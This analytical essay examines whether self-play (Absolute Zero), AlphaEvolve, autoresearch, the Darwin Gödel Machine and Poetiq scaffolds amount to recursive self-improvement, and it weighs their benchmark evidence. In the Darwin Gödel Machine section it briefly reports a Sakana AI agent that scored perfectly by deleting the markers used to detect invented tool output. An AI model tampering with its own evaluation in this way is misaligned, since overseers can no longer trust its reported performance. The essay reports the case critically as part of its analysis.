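Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied self-play to a language model. The same model acts as a proposer, which writes coding tasks, and as a solver, which attempts them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. If the program adds up the even numbers in a list, for example, the input [1, 2, 4] gives the output 6. The solver then faces one of three kinds of question:

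- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that works. Here [6] would also be correct.
- Induction: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The solver sees half of the examples, and its program must also work on the other half.

A Python code executor rejects proposals that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results on two runs. It also computes the correct output and checks the solver's answer. The researchers supplied only one task, a trivial program that returns its input.

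The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it earns nothing when s is 0 or 1. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.875. Both rewards train the same set of weights.

The gains extended well beyond these puzzles. Absolute Zero started with a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for coding, with 7 billion parameters (weights), and raised the model's average on standard coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. The model's average in mathematics, which it had not practised, rose by 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1. Zhao and colleagues report that six models other teams had trained on coding problems chosen by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

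That comparison somewhat overstates Absolute Zero's advantage. Four of the six models started from a different version of Qwen2.5, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so a fairer comparison is Absolute Zero's gain of about 15 points against their gain of about 4, which is still a large difference. Models trained directly on human-chosen mathematics problems did better in that subject, and the best averaged 45.8.

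Later tests also showed broad gains. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Absolute Zero on a newer 4-billion-parameter model. Its score on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects, rose from 37.2 to 52.7, but its score on BBEH, another test of general reasoning, rose only from 7.3 to 8.3.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared models trained with Absolute Zero to the same models before that training, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better when only a few attempts counted. When many counted, the original models caught up and scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, rather than enabling them to solve problems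 that were previously out of reach. For example, a model that used to solve a problem once in 50 attempts might now solve it in half of them, which is a useful improvement.

### Broad gains from a fixed method

AlphaZero's gains stayed within one game, while Absolute Zero's spread from code puzzles to mathematics and other subjects. Yet people designed both learning methods, and neither system rewrites its own. For Absolute Zero, they chose the three kinds of question, the reward formulas, the prompts for each role, the code executor's checks and the rule that turns rewards into new weights. A model that has become much better at mathematics still trains under the same rules in the next round. Breadth therefore does not make a loop recursive, because a system can improve at many subjects without changing how it produces its next improvement.

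A good reply is that a stronger proposer may already be a better improver, because the proposer decides what the model will practise and its weights change in every round. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) supports this reading. It lists the strategy for acquiring data among the choices that recursive self-improvement can revise but ordinary machine learning usually fixes in advance. AlphaZero is similar, since a stronger network makes the search stronger, which produces better training targets.

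*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a lasting change alters how the system produces its next improvement. Read literally, this definition could include both AlphaZero and Absolute Zero. But the survey classes systems as precursors when the outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed, and that description fits both systems better. The label depends on what counts as part of the improver, so it is more useful to measure how much the changing part contributes.

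*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a suitable control, in which the initial improver stays fixed while the rest of the system gets better. Zhao and colleagues ran something close to it by training the model only as a solver. This raised the overall average from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both roles were trained, so about 80% of the gain came without training the proposer. However, both roles share the same weights, so training the solver changed the proposer too. The experiment shows that practice at proposing added little, but it cannot show how much a better model helps as a proposer.

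Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept the two roles in separate models, which allowed them to freeze the proposer completely. The solver soon learned all it could from the frozen proposer, so it clearly matters that the proposer changes. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's proposer does write harder questions as training goes on. But harder questions may only keep pace with the solver, which would let it keep improving but not necessarily any faster.

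In the toy model, the reply holds only if the coupling between skill at solving and skill at teaching is above zero. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for this link in small experiments with Absolute Zero's tasks. They estimated how much reusable structure a model could learn from the proposer's data, leaving out noise and anything trivially easy. Stronger models wrote tasks with more to learn from, but when one model continued training through self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply and did not rise steadily. The researchers consider it unclear whether a better solver reliably becomes a better proposer.

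### What happens over many rounds

If a stronger proposer made each round more productive, long runs should show it. Most show the opposite. Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds on the same 4-billion-parameter model, and all six improved, levelled off and then declined. They looked most closely at R-Zero, which also pairs a question-writer with a solver but has no code executor. It treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. On 500 mathematics problems that the loop had not trained on, the results were:

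| Round | Solved, one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.4 |

By round 15 the model was much worse than at round 2, and it had fewer ways of reaching a correct answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition. After each round they trained a small language model on the questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's material than the material it had trained on. By round 3 it predicted the new material no worse, so there was little left to learn, and accuracy peaked one round later. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which new questions are worded differently but exercise the same skills.

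*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that AlphaZero avoided this problem because what gets verified differs between games and language. AlphaZero's opponent can become harder to beat only by playing better, whereas a question-writer can earn its reward with questions that are hard for uninteresting reasons, such as needless complexity. Bailey and colleagues saw this happen in formal mathematics, where a program checks every proof. In one long run, more than 80% of the generated problems eventually required proving that one of several statements was true, and these convoluted problems did not help the solver.

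Their remedy was a third role, the Guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem that the solver has not yet proved. Self-play with the Guide kept producing gains for 200 rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model ended up solving more of about 3,300 target theorems than a model almost 100 times larger did with four attempts at each. The smaller model had spent all 200 rounds on those same theorems, so the result shows that the loop can keep going but is little evidence of transfer. The Guide did not change during the run. It was a copy of the starting model with a little extra training in answer format, and the researchers had refined its instructions beforehand by reading the generated problems to find flaws.

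Other successful remedies also rely on parts that the loop does not improve. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares the reward with the gate, the filter that decides which proposed tasks enter training. A strict gate kept self-play stable under every reward tested, and no reward kept it stable without the gate. Absolute Zero's executor does some of this filtering. Wang and colleagues stopped training when the new material ran out, then added outside problems, which raised the mathematics average by a further 2.1 points. The evidence from 2026 suggests that well-designed supervision can sustain self-play for a long time, but it gives little sign that the loop gets better at improving itself.

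A direct test would compare proposers from different rounds, as the MetaRSI-v1 experiment compared an updated improver with the original. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) also requires the gain to appear on tasks not used in the improvement procedure. For Absolute Zero, the test would pair an early proposer and a late one with identical untrained solvers and measure which solver learned more mathematics. A proposer that had only learned to write harder questions could easily do worse, because an untrained solver would fail all of them and learn nothing.

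## A faster kernel: AlphaEvolve and the cost of training its own model

In self-play, a model improves under fixed training rules. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has improved part of the training process. In 2025 it sped up a kernel, a small low-level program that runs one heavy calculation on an AI chip. Google uses this kernel to train its Gemini language models, and AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. So a very narrow gain might benefit the system that produced it.

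### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system for problems where a computer can score the answer. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. Prompt. The system picks one program from a pool of earlier attempts, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
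2. Edit. A language model proposes changes to the chosen program.
3. Score. The engineer's function runs the edited program. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs drop out cheaply.
4. Store. The new program joins the pool and can appear in later prompts.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplies many of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones. The pool holds a variety of programs because a mediocre one may contain an idea that proves useful later. Karpathy's autoresearch is simpler, since it keeps only the best version so far and builds on it.

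AlphaEvolve works on many kinds of problems. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. But each run produces a solution to only one problem, and finding a better way to pack spheres doesn't help the next run find a faster kernel.

### Small savings across Google's computers

Much of the work in training a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The kernel divides each multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, using the kernel's measured running time as the score. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and held back the other half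 for testing.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The overall saving was smaller because the kernel accounted for little of the training time. If it now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, its running time fell by about 19%, so it must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even an instant kernel would have saved only that 5%, and a second 23% speedup would save about 0.8%.

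To keep saving time, AlphaEvolve therefore has to move on to other programs. Its general search method makes this possible, and Novikov and colleagues report three further results at Google:

- Data centres. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines, so that fewer machines run out of memory while their processors sit idle. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain.
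- Chip design. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. The researchers give no figure for the saving, and note that later design tools found the same improvement independently, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.
- Attention. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, the central calculation in most language models, by 32%. This kernel belonged to a model already in use, so the gain made that model cheaper to run, not to train.

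People still have to set up each new problem, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of mathematical discovery with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would guide the system to valid solutions.

### The path back to Gemini

For the faster kernel to make AlphaEvolve better at finding kernels, four things have to happen in turn.

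| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve finds a faster kernel | Shown: 23% faster on average |
| The faster kernel makes training cheaper | Shown: 1% less training time, with the new rule in regular use |
| Cheaper training leads to a better model | Assumed |
| A better model finds better kernels | Partly tested, on a different problem |

Cheaper training does not by itself improve a model. The new rule changes how the kernel divides up a multiplication, not what it calculates. If Google trained Gemini on the same data for the same number of steps, it would get essentially the same model 1% sooner. The model would be better only if Google spent the saving on more training or experiments, and Google could instead spend it on serving customers.

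Some evidence supports the last link. Novikov and colleagues repeated a search for matrix multiplication methods using only a small model, and got clearly worse results than with the usual mix of small and large models. But that difference in model quality is probably far greater than any that 1% more computing could produce, and the experiment did not involve kernels.

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the system made training its own underlying models more efficient. The models that ran the search had already been trained, so the benefit goes to later versions. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the gains "moderate" and say feedback takes "on the order of months" to reach the next AlphaEvolve.

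Suppose that all four links hold. A training run that used to take 100 days now takes 99. In the original 100 days, Google could do 100/99, or about 1.01 times, as much training, so its effective computing power has risen by about 1%. Now suppose that each gain makes possible a further gain one tenth its size. In per cent, the total is

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11

The feedback adds only about 0.11 percentage points to the original 1%. If each pass took six months, the extra 0.1% would arrive after half a year and the next 0.01% after a year. The one-tenth ratio is only an illustration, but changing it doesn't affect the total much unless the ratio is high. A ratio of one half gives a total of 2%, and nine tenths gives 10%. The improvements would continue without fading only if each gain led to another at least as large.

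AlphaEvolve may have more promising ways to improve itself. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini to reproduce what the current one achieves only with AlphaEvolve's help. This would raise the model's ability directly and probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too.

AlphaEvolve can also improve part of its own method during a run. The language model suggests instructions for its own prompts, and these evolve in a separate pool. When the researchers switched this off in the search for matrix multiplication methods, the results got worse. This is better evidence than the kernel of a gain in the capacity to improve, because the instructions shape every later proposal. But it comes from only one problem and does not show that the evolved instructions would help with others.

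### Autoresearch: a larger gain without a path back

Karpathy's autoresearch also makes training cheaper. It ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*).

Karpathy tested the changes in nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. Its leaderboard records how long eight AI chips take to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a set of 22 tests. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, but its changes cut the time for a 24-layer model from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. All of the improvements in that version came from autoresearch.

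The agent's 20 changes might not have transferred to a deeper model. An earlier leaderboard entry describes a batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights) that suited the 12-layer model but not one with 26 layers. Karpathy found that the larger model did better with twice the batch size, and set a new record by making that change. The agent's changes did hold up at twice the original depth, although only within one codebase and on the same training data.

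The record just before the agent's cut the time from about 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%, mainly by switching to a different dataset, which a nanochat user had discovered. That one human suggestion saved more than twice as much, in percentage terms, as the agent's 20 changes together.

Unlike Gemini, the model that autoresearch improves has no role in the next round of research, so Kahn says the experiment "wasn't quite" recursive self-improvement. In the arithmetic above, its feedback ratio is zero and its total gain stays at 11%. Gemini's 1% gain would need a ratio of about 0.91 to reach the same percentage. A gain that feeds back into later research can still be small, although 1% of the cost of training Gemini is worth far more than 13 minutes on eight chips.

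Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to build the missing path. He describes groups of agents that tune small models and try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges". He considers this a matter of engineering, but acknowledges that it is much more complex at scale than in his own training program, which had only 630 lines.

Some critics replied that autoresearch mostly rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for better model designs and settings that companies have used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. If the critics are right, loops like this have long been part of AI development without causing runaway progress, but that history is weak evidence about what the new agents can do if Karpathy is right about the difference.

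It is also unclear how long such an agent can keep finding improvements without new ideas from people. Karpathy has said that a second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, after he told the agent to look for inspiration in another project on fast training. Some of the gain came from changes to the model's design, not just its settings. But Karpathy improved the instructions himself, so the second round is not evidence that the agent had become a better researcher.

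The AI company Prime Intellect found a similar dependence when it ran agents on a related training contest. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

### What Google has reported since

Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. It also found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, in two days, when this had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and none of these results shows that a saving from one version of AlphaEvolve improved the next.

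Google's strongest statement came in November 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's progress and its faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This self-improvement covers much more than kernels. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

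Shortly before, Kavukcuoglu had said on the company's podcast that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. This is consistent with his newspaper interview if he was using Jack Clark's "prosaic" sense of the term in the interview and Clark's "maximalist" sense on the podcast. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents now run experiments for the next Gemini and control part of the laboratory's computing budget, but that Google has not disclosed how large a part.

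The release schedule is weak evidence that each generation of Gemini helps to build the next. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth. They look more like variants of one generation than four successive generations. Kavukcuoglu's account is good evidence that AI now does a meaningful part of the work on Gemini, but it includes no figures, so we can't tell from it how much faster that work goes or whether each model speeds it up more than the last.

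### An outside program, or the process that makes the system?

One reading of the kernel result is that AlphaEvolve improved a program outside itself. Its models, search method and scoring did not change after the search, and Google could have given the new rule to a rival without making AlphaEvolve any less capable. Sunehag's criterion probably supports this reading, for the same reason that it excludes gains from a faster chip.

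The other reading is that AlphaEvolve improved the process that makes it. Gemini proposes the edits, so making its training more efficient makes it easier to produce the models that propose later edits. A faster kernel for a video game would not have this effect. This reading fits the loosest use of "recursive self-improvement", which refers to AI that contributes to faster AI development.

Both readings of the event are accurate, but the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at making improvements, and the kernel result does not establish that this happened. AlphaEvolve has a well-measured first half of a feedback loop and a plausible second half. Autoresearch has a larger percentage gain and better public evidence of transfer between model sizes, but it lacks the second half of the loop.

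The kernel also shows how a narrow gain could become a general one. The tiling rule is useful for only one calculation on one kind of chip, but if Google uses the saved time to train a better Gemini, that model may improve at law, medicine and mathematics as well as at writing kernels. However, the 23% gain in the kernel is only a 1% gain in training, and the model would improve only as much as 1% more training allows.

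In principle, Google could test the missing links by training two versions of Gemini, one with the saved time spent on extra training and one without. It would then run AlphaEvolve with each version on the same new kernel, with the same budget. The difference would probably be too small to detect. When Karpathy trained a nanochat model seven times with identical settings, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, a spread of more than 6%. A convincing test would need a saving much larger than 1% or the accumulated savings of many passes.

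## A higher coding score: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A faster kernel takes months to reach the next AlphaEvolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine benefits from its own improvements much sooner, because it is a coding agent that edits its own source code, and the edited agent can make the next edit after a short test. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) names the system after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite helps. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

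### How the agents edit themselves

The system begins with a single coding agent built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views and edits files, but it can only show or overwrite a file as a whole. An archive stores this agent and its working descendants. One round goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent. The system draws an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
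2. Diagnose. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. Edit. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming assignment and carries it out on its own code. The result is a child.
4. Test. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
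5. Store. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor gives more weight to agents with high scores, and the second spreads out the attempts by reducing an agent's weight as it has more children. An agent at 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent at 20%. Weak agents therefore still have a chance of being chosen, which turned out to be useful, since the best agent's lineage included two agents that had scored below their parents.

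The loop changes only the scaffold. The model's weights, o1's role, the archive's rules and the formula above all stay as people set them. People also wrote some of the goals. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reports, based on the public logs, that some rounds on one benchmark skip the failed task and begin with a standing instruction, such as reducing the number of empty answers.

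### Is self-editing just more coding?

The system picks parents by how well they code, but the loop needs parents that are good at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues use coding ability as a measure of that skill. Changing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that solves more coding problems should be better at changing itself. In the toy model, this amounts to assuming a coupling well above zero.

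The developers link coding scores to self-improvement with varying confidence. Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, presents the link as a result in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, saying that a better coding score means the system "has also gotten better at improving itself". Zhang and colleagues call the link a key assumption, and repeat in their discussion of limitations that the work assumes "coding benchmarks are a good reflection of the agent's ability to self-improve". They suggest that a later system might let the tasks change along with the agents, so that self-improvement would no longer depend on a single objective.

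The assumption is reasonable for carrying out an edit. An agent that can replace a single line no longer has to rewrite a 300-line file to fix it, whether the file is part of someone else's project or the agent's own code. The argument does not apply outside coding, because an agent that gets better at grading essays has not practised any skill that self-editing uses.

Improvement also requires deciding what to change, and o1 does this without the coding agent. It is the same model in round 80 as in round 1. A better coding agent will carry out o1's proposals more reliably, but there is no particular reason for the proposals to get better. This resembles the earlier example in which skill at improving equals the lower of coding and judgement, except that here the loop cannot raise judgement at all. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and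 they write that nothing fundamental prevents an agent from diagnosing itself.

### What the scores rose from

The first benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real problems reported by users of open-source Python software. The agent must find and repair the fault, and hidden tests check the repair. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of 225 difficult exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. Its public leaderboard allows a second attempt after a failure, but Zhang and colleagues allowed only one, so their scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

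The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves a tool that shows selected lines of a file and another that replaces a specific piece of text. They also began to retry when an answer was empty or changed only test files, to summarise conversations that grew too long, and to write several solutions and have a model pick the best.

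These are sensible changes, and human designers had already made similar ones. The hand-built agent OpenHands scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their starting agent simple to leave room for visible improvement. The 30-point rise therefore brought a simple agent roughly to the level that good human engineering had already reached. That is notable for an automatic process, but it is weak evidence of how far the process could improve an agent that started strong. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer run.

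The tasks are less varied than the benchmark's name suggests. All 200 came from three software projects, 153 of them from the web framework Django. The same tasks were also used to choose the best agent, so the 50.0% is not a held-out score.

Polyglot gives a better idea of how much this matters. The best score on the 50 tasks used during the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points rather than 24. If it solved the same 19 search tasks again, it solved about 50 of the other 175, almost all of which were new to it. That is 29%, roughly double the starting agent's 14%.

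Because o1 was shown the hidden tests, its proposals could in principle have included answers to them. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, and the result on the full Polyglot benchmark supports their finding. In a separate experiment, Sakana AI's researchers asked the system to stop its agents from inventing the output of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented output. A score that an agent can tamper with is not evidence of its skill at self-editing, but the hidden tests in the main experiment were much harder to tamper with.

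The absolute scores are now dated. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) lists a later self-editing agent that reached 93.3% on Polyglot. That agent used a much newer model, so the two scores are weak evidence of which loop is better.

### The control with a fixed improver

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it switched off. In the most informative of these controls, the starting agent makes every edit. The archive grows as before and its agents get better at coding, but no improved agent ever edits anything. These are the best scores in per cent, with Polyglot measured on the 50 search tasks:

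| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Keeps no archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

With the improver fixed, scores rose early and then tapered off. Li, Li and Li (2026) reason in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* that if one unchanging agent could account for the whole result, this version would have kept up with the full system. It didn't, so self-editing contributed something. The ten-point difference on Polyglot is also large compared with the variation between runs, because three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

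But a fixed improver still produced about 60% of the gain, or 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The archive mattered at least as much, since the version without one barely improved. A system that edited itself but always built on its best agent scored only slightly higher than one that explored widely with a fixed improver.

The budgets were not equal either. Each version ran for 80 rounds, but on SWE-bench the full system cost about $22,000 and the fixed-improver control about $10,000, or roughly $730 and $530 per point gained. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method which keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one which stalls. This is fair if the control really had stalled, since more money would not have helped it much. Still, because the full system cost more per point, it does less well by Sunehag's criterion, which counts the work behind each improvement,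 than it does in the table.

What exactly did self-editing contribute? The clearest difference is in how many edits left a working agent. Zhang and colleagues put the share at 51.3% for the full system and 32.5% for the fixed improver. He, who counts slightly differently, split each SWE-bench run in half:

| Who makes the edits | First half (%) | Second half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent edits itself | 43 | 55 |
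| The starting agent edits every descendant | 42 | 23 |

The two versions started at the same rate, but by the second half they were 32 points apart. Most of that gap came from the fixed improver getting worse, presumably because the code it had to edit looked less and less like its own. The self-editing agents improved from 43% to 55%, which is about 28% more working children per attempt. This gain in the capacity to improve counts under the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, but it is modest and, as He points out, a rate that starts at 43% can rise by a factor of 2.3 at most.

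He found no sign that better agents made better edits. In the SWE-bench run, the average edit to a working agent raised its score by 1.1 points. A typical edit fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. The gain did not grow with the quality of the parent agent, and it fell over successive generations. This evidence is weaker than it seems because better agents are also harder to improve, so an agent could become more skilled at making edits while its gains stayed flat. Nobody ran the test needed to separate these two effects, which is to give the starting and final agents the same code to improve.

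How can scores climb to 50% when the average edit does so little? He simulated the runs using edits that helped and hurt equally on average, and let the archive and the parent formula do the sorting. The results came close to the real ones:

| SWE-bench run | Best score, simulated (median, %) | Best score, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51 | 50 |
| Fixed improver | 44 | 39 |
| No archive | 24 | 23 |

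In the simulation, the full system beats the fixed improver mainly because more of its edits survive, so selection has more to choose from. He took the spread of the edits and the survival rates from the same runs, so a good match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The simulation shows that selection could have produced the curves without any agent getting better at editing, but not that it did.

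He's last test concerns the failure logs. If o1 learns something specific from a failed task, the resulting edit should fix that task more often than the parent's other failures. Across 145 edits in six runs, the edit fixed that task 12 times, when chance alone would have given about 16. The test is a little unfair because o1's instructions ask for general improvements. Early in one run, o1 responded to three unrelated failures with the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a range of lines, which was good advice regardless of the failure. Still, the logs seem to have influenced the edits very little. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which introduces a successor system, suggests this may be because each edit is based on one agent's attempt at one task. The successor compares attempts across tasks and lines of descent before it edits.

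### Where the gains transferred

Zhang and colleagues took finished agents and changed the model inside them or the benchmark they faced. Li and colleagues tabulate the results between benchmarks. In each case the starting agent provides the comparison:

| Agent evolved on | Moved to | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
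| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The first row is the most striking because its gain of 40.5 points is larger than the one the loop produced with its own model. Part of the reason is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from a low score, solving slightly fewer tasks in the bare scaffold than its predecessor did. The crude tools were apparently limiting it, and the evolved scaffold removed that limit. The same scaffold raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini by only 10 points, so its value depends a good deal on the model inside it.

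The Polyglot agent's improvements hardly transferred between models. Its gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points each come to about three exercises out of 225, a difference that a second run could easily reverse. Zhang and colleagues take all four results as a sign that the improvements generalise across models, and Sakana AI goes further, calling them "broadly transferable". The SWE-bench results support that kind of claim, but the Polyglot results suggest that the improvements the loop found there mostly helped o3-mini.

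Transfer between benchmarks was also lopsided. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly matching the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. From Polyglot to SWE-bench, only 4.5 of a possible 30 points carried over. A likely reason is that SWE-bench requires an agent to navigate a large project and change several files, while a Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing one file from scratch. Practice on SWE-bench therefore seems to cover much of what Polyglot requires, but not the reverse. So two loops running the same algorithm in the same field can differ greatly in how broad their gains are, depending on the tasks people chose.

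In the remaining test, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop on only the Python exercises in Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on the other five languages. It did somewhat worse there than an agent evolved on all six, though the two were comparable. It clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider, a popular coding agent that people had tuned on Polyglot for over a year, so the edits were evidently not specific to Python. This transfer is easier than it may sound, though, because the frozen model could already write Rust and Go. Only the scaffold had to carry over, and a step that retries after an empty answer works in any language.

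The tests show that the gain extends beyond a single test set, language or model, at least for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench. That makes it much broader than AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, although every test stays within programming. The tests do not show that a transferred agent is better at improving agents, because they only had it solve coding tasks. Testing that would mean putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both the starting scaffold and the evolved one, letting each edit itself for the same number of rounds at the same cost, and comparing how much each improved.

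The Polyglot run gives some reason to doubt that a coding score could stand in for such a test. The agents there used o3-mini to solve their exercises but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves. When the exercises were run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 32.0% and the final agent 33.3%. If the coding score measures skill at self-editing, that skill barely changed over 80 rounds. Yet by He's count, 75% of the edits in that run produced a working agent, compared with 23% when the starting agent made all the edits. Something about self-editing therefore helped a great deal but had little effect on the score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its potential for self-improvement.

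## Do discovered scaffolds work with other models? Poetiq and later tests

When researchers tried the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolds with other models, one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40.5 points and another added barely one point. In 2026, the company Poetiq reported more consistent gains. Its Meta-System, which builds scaffolds automatically, developed a scaffold using only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Poetiq then ran that scaffold unchanged with models from several other developers, and all of them scored higher than without it.

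The test was LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions. A model has to write a C++ program that gives the right output within limits on time and memory. The scaffold controls what to ask the model, combines answers from several calls and evaluates the solutions. Poetiq did not retrain any model. *Poetiq’s Meta-System Automatically Builds a Model-Agnostic Harness That Improved Every LLM Tested* (2026) gives the scores, from which the last column follows:

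| Model | Alone (%) | With the scaffold (%) | Share of failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 90.9 | 57 |
| GPT 5.5 High | 89.6 | 93.9 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 72.3 | 82.3 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 60 |

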